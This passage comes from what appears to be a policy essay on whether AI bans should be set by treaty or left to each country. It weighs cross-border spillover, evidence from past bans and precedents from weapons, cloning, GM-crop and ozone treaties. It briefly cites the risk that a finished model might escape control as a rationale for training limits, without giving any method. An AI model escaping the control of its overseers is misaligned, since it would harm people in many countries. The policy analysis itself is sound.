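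| Training a very large model | Disputed | Depends on the risk of losing control of it |

Facial recognition has some effects abroad. Cameras scan tourists, and a government may use them to find exiles' relatives. A company may also sell its software to police in a neighbouring country, but they cannot lawfully use it for anything that country has banned. National bans therefore still achieve most of what their supporters want. The EU's default ban with optional national exceptions partly fits the test.

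How a model is released matters as much as its capability. If a company keeps a hacking model on its own servers, its home government can order the company to cut off customers who attack foreign hospitals. Once anyone can download the model, no government can recall it. A treaty could reasonably leave hosted hacking models to national regulators and ban only the release of downloadable ones.

The case for a common limit on training large models is that a finished model might escape control, or someone might steal it, and people in other countries could be harmed. Training does not in itself hurt anyone abroad, and most models above a given size may never do so either. A limit on training therefore catches many activities with no spillover in order to stop a few whose spillover could be enormous. It makes most sense to people who think the danger could arise during training, before a regulator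 has anything to test.

Schwab and colleagues found few national bans on AI models that help with weapons or hacking. This is roughly what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that bans such a model bears the full burden of the ban but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Existing criminal laws may also explain part of the pattern.

### Disputes over the size of the spillover

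One objection to the economic test is that governments disagree about the size of the spillover, so two governments can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. In the mixed example, a common ban was better once the spillover exceeded 0.22. Suppose the spillover is 3 if the worst fears about a technology are right and 0 if they are wrong. A government that gives those fears a one-in-ten chance expects a spillover of 0.3 and should support the ban. A government that gives them a one-in-twenty chance expects 0.15 and should prefer national choice.

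AI experts are divided over whether the risk reaches about this level. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The level of risk also affects whether an agreement could last. In Gan's model, cooperation is worth less to both countries if full-speed development carries a 25% risk for the leader instead of 75%. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement then becomes unaffordable almost immediately.

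Benefits cross borders too. A model developed in one country may help find a drug used worldwide. If such benefits outweigh the harms abroad, governments acting alone will ban too much, because they ignore what foreigners lose from a ban. Governments also have reasons to bias their estimates of the harm abroad. One with a leading AI company will be inclined to understate it, while one with no AI industry has little to lose by overstating it.

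Governments sometimes disagree about whether an effect is a harm. China bans AI output that undermines national unity, so it could describe a foreign chatbot that defends Taiwanese independence as a harm crossing its border. Most democracies would call it free speech. The economic test cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes each country's view of harm as given. A common list is easier to defend if it covers only effects that every party would count as a harm at home, such as an epidemic or a power cut.

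Even then, nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes that dangerous. The laboratory experiments summarised in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that this kind of uncertainty is bad for cooperation. Players contribute money to keep their group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a large loss. Groups can usually avoid crossing it if they know where it is, but cooperation tends to collapse if they do not. Players who are uncertain still contribute more than they would if there were no threshold.

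A treaty can set a precise limit anyway, as Scher and colleagues do for training. Everyone then knows the rule, but a government that thinks the danger begins much higher will still be tempted to exceed the limit.

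## Whether bans hold back useful research and products

A precise limit on training would also stop harmless models. Opponents of AI bans often make the broader complaint that bans prevent more good work than bad. They have four drawbacks in mind, and a ban like the EU's on software that infers workers' emotions could have all four.

Such a ban stops harmless products that fit its wording, perhaps including a headset that tells call-centre workers, and nobody else, when they sound tense.

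A ban can also have a chilling effect, where people abandon lawful, useful work because the ban is broad or its scope is unclear. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety, and the AI Act's recitals state that tiredness is not an emotion, so a lorry manufacturer may install a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep. If the manufacturer wants the camera to detect anger as well, it needs legal advice. Suppose it expects a profit of €1 million from the feature but sees a 5% chance of a €30 million fine. The expected fine is €1.5 million, so it drops the feature, even though a court would probably have allowed it.

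Some developers may respond to a ban by moving to a country without one and taking their investors with them. A ban also makes it harder to learn whether it is needed. If no employer may use a type of software, for example, nobody can observe whether its use at work does the harm that legislators feared.

### How breadth changes the result

Suppose a country's developers are working on 100 AI projects. Five would each do 40 units of harm, and the other 95 would each bring 3 units of benefit on the same scale. A wide ban covers all 100 projects, while a narrow ban covers 20, including four of the five harmful ones.

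| Ban | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide | 200 | 285 | −85 |
| Narrow | 160 | 48 | 112 |
| Narrow, and developers abandon ten lawful projects | 160 | 78 | 82 |

With these values, a ban is worthwhile if more than about 7% of the projects it covers are harmful. The share is 5% for the wide ban and 20% for the narrow one, so only the narrow ban passes this test. The narrow ban would do more harm than good only if it also led developers to abandon at least 38 lawful projects, nearly half of the harmless ones outside the ban.

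The result depends heavily on how severe the harm is. If each harmful project did harm of 1,000, the wide ban would gain 4,715 and the narrow ban 3,952, because the one extra harmful project that the wide ban stops would outweigh the 79 extra harmless ones. The innovation argument is therefore weakest against bans meant to prevent a catastrophe, as long as the danger is real. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the danger was real would expect harm of 10 from each suspect project, and even the narrow ban would then lose 8.

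### Italy without ChatGPT

Nobody can count harmful projects in advance. The best available evidence comes from cases where a government suddenly restricted something and researchers compared the people affected with similar people elsewhere.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off Italian users of ChatGPT the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training. The ban lasted four weeks and affected only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

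Several researchers have studied the effect on programmers, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a detailed public record of their work. The earliest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. It measured output by releases of finished software, which only about 2% of these programmers made on a typical day, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

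Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it for more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code whose faults they could not recognise, or had been distracting them.

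Four days may be too short to detect a loss that builds slowly. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages, their measure of learning, by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. They also found that ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, the opposite of what the four-day comparison suggests.

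The longer window is an advantage, but the 6.4% seems high. It is an average over all programmers, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out about the earlier work. If a quarter of them relied on it, each would have had to lose about 26% of their output, which is a large drop from losing an early 2023 chatbot while Copilot was still available. Some Italians also got around the ban, and searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. That would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a ban nobody could evade.

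Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked companies by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. They estimated that the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value during the ban, compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not fall significantly, perhaps because the ban protected large established companies from new competitors.

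Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly destroy 9% of a company's future profits. Investors were more likely pricing in the chance of further bans, and the exposed companies had still not rebounded two months after ChatGPT returned. If so, the 9% mostly reflects uncertainty about regulation. The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), does not mention the 9% and instead reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban.

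### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. This was also a ban, although the government imposed it through export controls.

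Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used only an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80% on a widely used coding test, and Opus 4.8 69%. While Fable 5 was suspended, most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8.

Hua measured how often these programmers' proposed code changes became part of a project within seven days. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3, so the ban may have had no effect. The programmers also did not slow down, each proposing an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

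This measure would miss many kinds of loss. About 93% of the changes were going through before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had approved 95% of their own changes, so the rate measures whether they were satisfied rather than whether the code was good. Three days is also too short for people to have built much around a new model.

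Still, the result makes sense, because most people carry on as before when a ban removes one product and leaves a close substitute. A capability ban would be harsher because it would remove every model that could do the forbidden thing, including the substitutes. Ordinary users would lose little only if they rarely needed the banned ability, such as designing a virus.

The suspension may have had a larger chilling effect abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. If they act on that warning, they will give up lawful uses of American models long after the ban has ended, and a count of code changes in June will not include that loss.

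### American limits on stem-cell research

Chatbot bans that lasted a few weeks show little about how bans affect research that takes years. A better case is research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal grants to work on cell lines that already existed. This was not a ban, because scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

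In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers on these cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that had its own breakthrough in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. If American work on stem cells fell behind foreign work while American work on RNA interference did not, the policy was probably responsible.

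American stem-cell research was 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003, averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

The limits discouraged lawful work as well as the work they targeted. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field." He could use private money, but that meant raising it and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

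Richer institutions could afford this. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Work with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not in later years, which suggests that some Americans continued their research with partners in less restrictive countries.

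The estimate compares the United States with everywhere else, so if a project moved from California to Britain, US research would fall, foreign research would rise, and the estimate would overstate the world's loss. The decline also began in 2001, and scientists spent most of that year waiting to learn what the new president would allow. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged research more than the policy did.

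Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a restriction can hold back a field for years. A ban on the research itself would probably hold it back longer, because it would also stop privately funded work like Harvard's. A funding limit alone would have little effect on the leading AI companies, which do not depend on government grants.

### AI rules and investment

Much of the debate in Europe is about investment. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that some executives signed open letters warning that the AI Act would lead companies to relocate. Such letters are evidence of what companies fear or want legislators to believe, but not of whether any companies later relocated.

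The best measurements concern an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts the use of personal data but does not ban any technology. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by Jia, Jin and colleagues of 97,717 investments in young companies between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The declines were largest for companies that work with data and companies that had never raised money before.

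European investors did not cut back significantly, and the American pullback eased over time. Some Americans stayed in the market by joining deals led by a European investor, so part of the 21% drop reflects a change of role rather than a withdrawal. Two of the researchers received support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank. The results still fit the claim that strict rules deter some foreign investment, at least for the first year or two.

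Research on the AI Act itself has found less effect. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI medical devices over six years and found no sustained, significant change in regulatory approvals or patent filings after the EU announced the Act. The partial exception was a set of OECD data, in which the averages for EU and other countries differed. Industry critics describe a much worse situation. One critic, Hovestadt, said that the difficulty of finding investors for AI products should alarm the industry, and wanted the Act repealed for medical technology, according to RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory specialists.

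Both could be right, since the announcement came years before companies had to comply with anything. But we can't learn much about bans from either. Hovestadt complains that the Act adds rules for medical devices that EU law already covers. The ban on social scoring, for example, is unlikely to affect a company that makes heart monitors.

Raw investment totals are even less helpful. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so a single deal can make a country's investment seem to rise or fall sharply in the year after a new rule. In 2025, computing infrastructure received 65% of Europe's AI venture capital in one count and 28% in another that included only EU members.

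### When a ban leads to new research

A ban can also prompt research, because people look for another way to get what they wanted. The best evidence comes from the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compares 14 molecules that experts had identified as the most promising substitutes for CFCs with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the Montreal Protocol, patents that mentioned the substitutes rose by about 400% and scientific articles by about 500%. A more cautious method, which uses a weighted mix of the other chemicals as the comparison, put the increases at 135% and 180%. Both increases became clear two to three years after governments signed the treaty.

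Some people argue that industry accepted the treaty because it already had the substitutes. Dugoua replies that companies hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them in 1987, but the number of patents rose gradually. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but someone still had to test whether they were toxic and adapt them to millions of existing machines.

Not every ban has this effect. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and research on the 14 molecules barely changed. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays, which already existed and cost little. The Montreal Protocol covered uses with no easy replacement, gave companies years to adapt, and put competitors in many countries under the same limits. A company that faces a ban in only one country may find it cheaper to leave that market than to invent a substitute.

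More patents on substitutes do not prove that innovation increased overall, since the same chemists might otherwise have invented something else. But the treaty did not stop research in the industry.

Whether AI bans would work the same way depends on what developers would try to invent. The EU's new ban on image generators that lack adequate safeguards against making fake nudes gives companies a reason to build better safeguards, which would benefit everyone. A ban on releasing models that help make pathogens could likewise encourage developers to find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. But under a limit on training size, the obvious substitute for a larger training run is a more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research on such methods, so it would prohibit the kind of invention that made the Montreal Protocol a success.

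### Clear limits and narrow limits

Supporters of bans also claim that clear limits help developers by reducing uncertainty. The EDPS made this argument for red lines in the Council of Europe's convention. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), one of the AI Act's goals is to give investors regulatory clarity. In their master's thesis on the AI Act, *The impact of AI regulation on startup formation*, Napodano and Seratoni Gualdoni (2025) stress predictable rules and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

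The claim is plausible. In the lorry example, if the regulator published guidance that cut the perceived chance of a fine from 5% to 1%, the expected fine would fall to €300,000, less than the expected profit, and the manufacturer would go ahead. Events in Italy and in American stem-cell research also suggest that people react strongly when they do not know what a government will do next. But neither case compares a clear ban with a vague one, so they support the claim only indirectly.

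A clear ban can still be much too broad. Developers would know exactly what a limit of 10²⁴ training operations prohibits, but the limit would block many harmless models. A ban on "manipulative" chatbots might cover far fewer products and still deter makers of sales assistants and therapy apps, because they couldn't be sure where persuasion becomes manipulation. Negotiators who want to protect innovation have to consider separately how much a ban covers and how clearly it is defined, and they may have to accept a broader ban to get a clearer one, or a less clear ban to get a narrower one.

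### Narrow bans or national ones

The argument that bans hold back innovation is an objection to broad bans, and it applies equally to national laws and treaties. Someone who cares only about innovation should therefore prefer a narrow treaty to a broad national law.

National discretion does limit the damage from a ban that is too wide. If a single country adopts the wide ban and all 100 projects move abroad, that country loses the jobs, but the world keeps both the benefit of 285 and the harm of 200. If every country adopts the same ban, the projects have nowhere to go, so the world loses the benefit and avoids the harm. A common ban therefore increases both the good that a well-aimed ban does and the damage that a badly aimed one does, which is a reason to make common bans narrower than national ones.

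A common ban also affects what governments can learn. Suppose ten countries are considering the narrow ban, and there is an even chance that the fears behind it are right. If they are right, each country gains 112 a year from the ban. If they are wrong, the four suspect projects would do no harm, and each country loses 48 a year in benefits by banning them. The average gain is 32 a year per country, so every government has reason to adopt the ban. But if the fears are wrong, the ten countries together lose 480 a year, and under a common ban nobody may run the projects that would reveal the mistake.

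If one country permits the projects for a year, it loses an average of 32 once. In return, there is an even chance that all ten countries learn they can regain the 480 every year. Each government would rather let a neighbour run the trial, so national discretion does not guarantee that anyone will, but governments disagree often enough that one of them usually does. For example, EU members that have kept the default ban on live facial recognition can see how many suspects the Swedish police find with it and how many innocent people they stop.

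Learning from one country's trial works only when that country bears the harm. A government that permitted models able to help design a pathogen would put people everywhere at risk, and one bad result could be irreversible. Closed laboratory tests are a much better way to learn about such dangers than a national trial. A common ban on release can leave those tests legal, as the EU does for most research before a product reaches the market. It would then prevent much less learning than a common ban on the research itself, which would prevent most of it.

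When national bans differ, narrow bans can add up to a wide one. Suppose ten countries each ban 20 projects. A developer who wants to sell everywhere has to avoid 20 projects if the lists are identical, but 65 if the countries share only 15 items and each adds five that no other country bans. Even without extra bans, ten different definitions of the same forbidden practice mean ten legal opinions, which a large company can afford but a start-up often cannot. American investors increasingly teamed up with Europeans who knew the local rules after the GDPR took effect, even though it was a single law covering the whole EU.

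Companies can reduce this problem when they run a service from their own computers, because they can switch features off country by country. OpenAI, for example, blocked all of Italy within a day. A developer can't control where people use a downloadable model, so it must either follow the strictest country's ban everywhere or accept that some users will break the law.

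## How earlier treaties divided the decision to ban

In negotiations since 1970, governments have agreed on common bans for biological and chemical weapons and common limits for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have mostly let each country decide whether to ban genetically modified crops. They broadly agreed that nobody should create a cloned baby, but failed to write a worldwide ban on it.

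### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne of anthrax powder milled fine enough to lodge in the lungs has no peaceful use. Because the test depends on purpose, the ban also covers germs that did not exist in 1972, including any designed with an AI model.

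The drawback is that someone has to judge the purpose, and the government responsible for the laboratory usually does so first. Switzerland joined with a reservation that it would decide for itself which equipment the ban covered, since hardly any equipment is useful only for germ warfare. According to the Red Cross overview *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the United States objected that states should not reserve such decisions for themselves. It wanted to judge equipment by its design, but according to the overview, few items would meet the American criteria.

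The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same kind of purpose test but adds lists and amounts. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as the nerve gas sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it, so most chemists are never inspected. The draft agreement on superintelligence similarly lets anyone train an AI model freely below a set threshold.

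A purpose test can also make the same substance legal in one place and illegal in another. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. According to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, laboratories found CS in grenade and soil samples from the front line in Ukraine on three occasions. Countries must declare what riot-control chemicals they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the inspectorate cannot verify that they use the gas only for policing. A ban on some uses of face-matching software would have the same weakness.

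Both treaties bind states, so they apply to private laboratories only through national law. Article IV of the biological treaty requires each party to take any national measures needed to prevent banned activity on its territory. Pearson and Sims, in *National Implementation Measures*, report that only some parties passed such laws. They argue that the cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 showed the importance of criminal penalties. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every UN member, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw the private acquisition of such weapons. The Council could in principle do the same for AI, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

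### What inspectors add

The biological treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate, where any of the five permanent members can block the request. In 2022, when Russia complained about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to send inspectors. A senior scientist described the programme after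 defecting in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The purpose test made the programme easier to hide, because a factory can grow germs for vaccines or weapons in the same tanks. Inspectors might have noticed that the buildings were too large or too well sealed for what they supposedly produced.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none has.

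Inspectors can miss parts of a weapons programme, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons it declared. The OPCW consistently reported that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete, but it could not establish how much was missing. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW visited 19 sites and obtained documents confirming that his government had deliberately hidden parts of the programme. In May 2026 its team found a large cache of weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW said he did not expect a completely accurate declaration.

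Inspectors are therefore much better at confirming a government's declarations than at finding hidden weapons. But inspections gave other countries a documented reason to distrust Syria for a decade, whereas the Soviet Union could dismiss suspicions about its germ weapons as propaganda.

Inspections do not seem to have deterred many countries from joining. The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, has 193, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which reproduces a paper by the inspectorate. Israel has signed but not ratified the chemical treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. That treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so countries had a commercial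 reason to accept the inspectors.

### Human cloning

To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell and make the egg grow into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a woman would then carry the embryo to birth. In research cloning, which diplomats called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days and destroy it. Negotiators could therefore ban the technique entirely or ban only one of its uses.

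France and Germany started the UN talks in 2001 by proposing a treaty against reproductive cloning. By 2003 there were two rival drafts. Costa Rica and 44 other countries, including the United States, Italy and Spain, wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted a common ban on reproductive cloning only. Belgium's draft would also have required each country to control research cloning, but let it choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation (UN News, 2003).

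The Belgian draft set a common minimum, so a country that opposed research cloning could still have banned it at home. That did not satisfy governments that thought it wrong to destroy a human embryo anywhere. The United States also argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be unenforceable, because once laboratories could make cloned embryos, somebody might implant one. Nigeria's delegate feared that developing countries would have to supply the millions of embryos researchers needed.

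In November 2003 Iran proposed postponing the question for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. India supported the delay because states disagreed on how to ban reproductive cloning, though all agreed that it should be banned. The General Assembly then shortened the delay to one year. According to CBS News, Costa Rica accepted this after realising it lacked the votes for its own draft. In November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a non-binding declaration.

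The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" could mean "because", in which case the declaration opposes all cloning. It could also mean "to the extent that", which would let each country decide whether research cloning is incompatible with those principles.

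Governments disagreed about whether the declaration called for a total ban, as their statements in the record published by the United Nations (2005) show. India voted against the text because it could be interpreted as calling for one. South Africa abstained, called the wording deliberately ambiguous and concluded that research cloning was consistent with it. Norway's own law prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, but it voted against the declaration for lack of consensus. Britain said that the Assembly had missed the chance to agree on a treaty because some countries would not let others permit research. Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life.

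Spain co-sponsored the draft for a total ban in 2003. After a change of government in 2004, it voted against the declaration and said it favoured research cloning. If the total ban had already become a treaty, the new government would have had to keep the old policy or withdraw.

European countries had agreed on a binding ban several years earlier. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The EDPS cites it as a precedent for AI red lines. The protocol allows no exceptions, even for public safety, although a party can leave on about three months' notice.

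The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) leaves each country to define "human being" and takes no position on cloning cells and tissue for medical research. The drafters thereby avoided the dispute that later ended the UN talks. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term meant only a person who has been born. On that reading, the protocol does not stop scientists from cloning an embryo for research, but a country that considers an embryo a human being could read the same text as a ban.

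The cloning protocol took effect in March 2001 and had 24 ratifications in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Nine more countries, including France and Italy, have signed but not ratified it, while Britain and Germany have never signed. The drafters lost countries that agreed with the ban because they attached a widely supported ban to a disputed treaty. A country can ratify the protocol only if it also ratifies the parent biomedicine convention, which prohibits creating embryos for research. A British minister told Parliament that the government fully supported the cloning ban, which British law already reflected, but was still consulting on the convention.

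Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in any country, including those that did not join the protocol. The protocol probably contributed little to this, because the procedure is dangerous, hardly anyone wants it, and many countries ban it under their own laws.

### Genetically modified crops

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, takes almost the opposite approach from the weapons treaties. It gives each importing country a procedure for deciding whether to accept a genetically modified crop, and bans no crop itself.

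Before a company can export a new kind of modified maize seed for planting, the importing country must receive a notification with details of the seed. The country has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and normally 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to allow the import, attach conditions or refuse. Silence does not count as consent. The country may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and may also consider the effects on its farmers, as long as it respects its other international obligations.

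The procedure is lighter for grain that people will eat or process, because nobody intends to plant it. The procedure does not apply to organisms intended for contained use, such as research in a sealed laboratory, though a country may regulate these under its own law.

More than 170 countries and the EU have joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, which all export genetically modified crops or seed, have not. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had approved no new modified crops since the late 1990s, and six of its members had banned crops that the EU had already approved.

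The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. It also found that the nine national bans were not based on a proper risk assessment, since the EU's own scientists had assessed the crops and found no sufficient reason to prohibit them. The EU pointed to the Cartagena Protocol, but the panel did not apply it because the countries bringing the case had not joined it. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether a country could ever ban them.

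This case matters for any treaty that leaves AI bans to each country, because a clause recognising a country's right to ban an imported AI service may not protect that country if the exporter stays outside the treaty and sues under a trade agreement. The ruling had a limited effect, however. The EU had already begun approving crops again, several national bans stayed in place, and the EU later settled with Canada and Argentina.

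In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make every member state accept the same genetically modified crops. It still assesses the risks and authorises each crop centrally, but a member state can ask the company to exclude its territory. If the company refuses, the government may ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, provided the ban doesn't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. This lets governments openly state objections unrelated to safety, which they previously had to present as new scientific evidence.

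By October 2015, 17 member states had asked for exclusions covering all or part of their territory, as had the Belgian region of Wallonia and three parts of the United Kingdom. The companies did not object. Spain continued to grow modified maize. Because pollen can cross borders, countries that grow such crops must take measures to protect neighbours that have banned them.

The opt-out covers growing crops but not importing them. The European Commission proposed extending it to food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected this, partly because members feared a return of border checks within the EU. National bans are much easier to combine with a common market when they cover an activity that stays in one place, such as farming, than when they cover a product that can cross borders, such as grain or a downloadable AI model.

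### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol set common limits on how much CFC each country could produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. It did not ban particular uses, so each country could choose how to stay under its limits. A government could, for example, ban CFCs in spray cans first and let refrigerator makers continue using them for a few more years, or the other way round.

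The Montreal Protocol gave an extra ten years to poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person. Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay poorer countries for the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had stayed out partly because of that cost.

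The treaty allows exemptions for essential uses. A use qualifies only if society needs it for health, safety or its basic functioning and there is no feasible alternative. The parties decide on each country's request together, so a government cannot decide alone that its industry is essential. Asthma inhalers were the main example, and some containing CFCs remained on sale in the United States until the end of 2011. Small amounts for laboratory work are also exempt.

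Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it met the treaty's limits. These rules gave countries a reason to join, and every UN member has now joined. The treaty does not allow reservations, but parties may adopt stricter rules.

Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying anything new. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the richer countries voting and most of the poorer ones. The adjustment normally binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned the original plan to halve CFC use into a complete phase-out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment,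 which binds only the countries that accept it.

The world has since phased out almost all the CFCs it once produced. Cheating has occurred, but it is hard to hide for long because the gases end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly.

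### The cases side by side

| Case | What countries agreed | Who decides | Treatment of research | Who stayed out | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Ban on germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | The parties jointly, but each judges its own laboratories first | Legal if peaceful | A few countries | A secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Ban on toxic chemicals meant as weapons | The parties jointly, with inspectors | Legal, with limits on the most dangerous chemicals | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Destruction of declared stockpiles, but Syria hid weapons |
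| Cloning, UN talks | A non-binding declaration | Each country | The main dispute | 34 votes against, 37 abstentions | No worldwide treaty |
| Cloning, European protocol | Ban on creating a genetically identical person | The parties jointly, but each defines "human being" | No position on cloning cells | Britain and Germany, among others | No confirmed cloned birth in any country |
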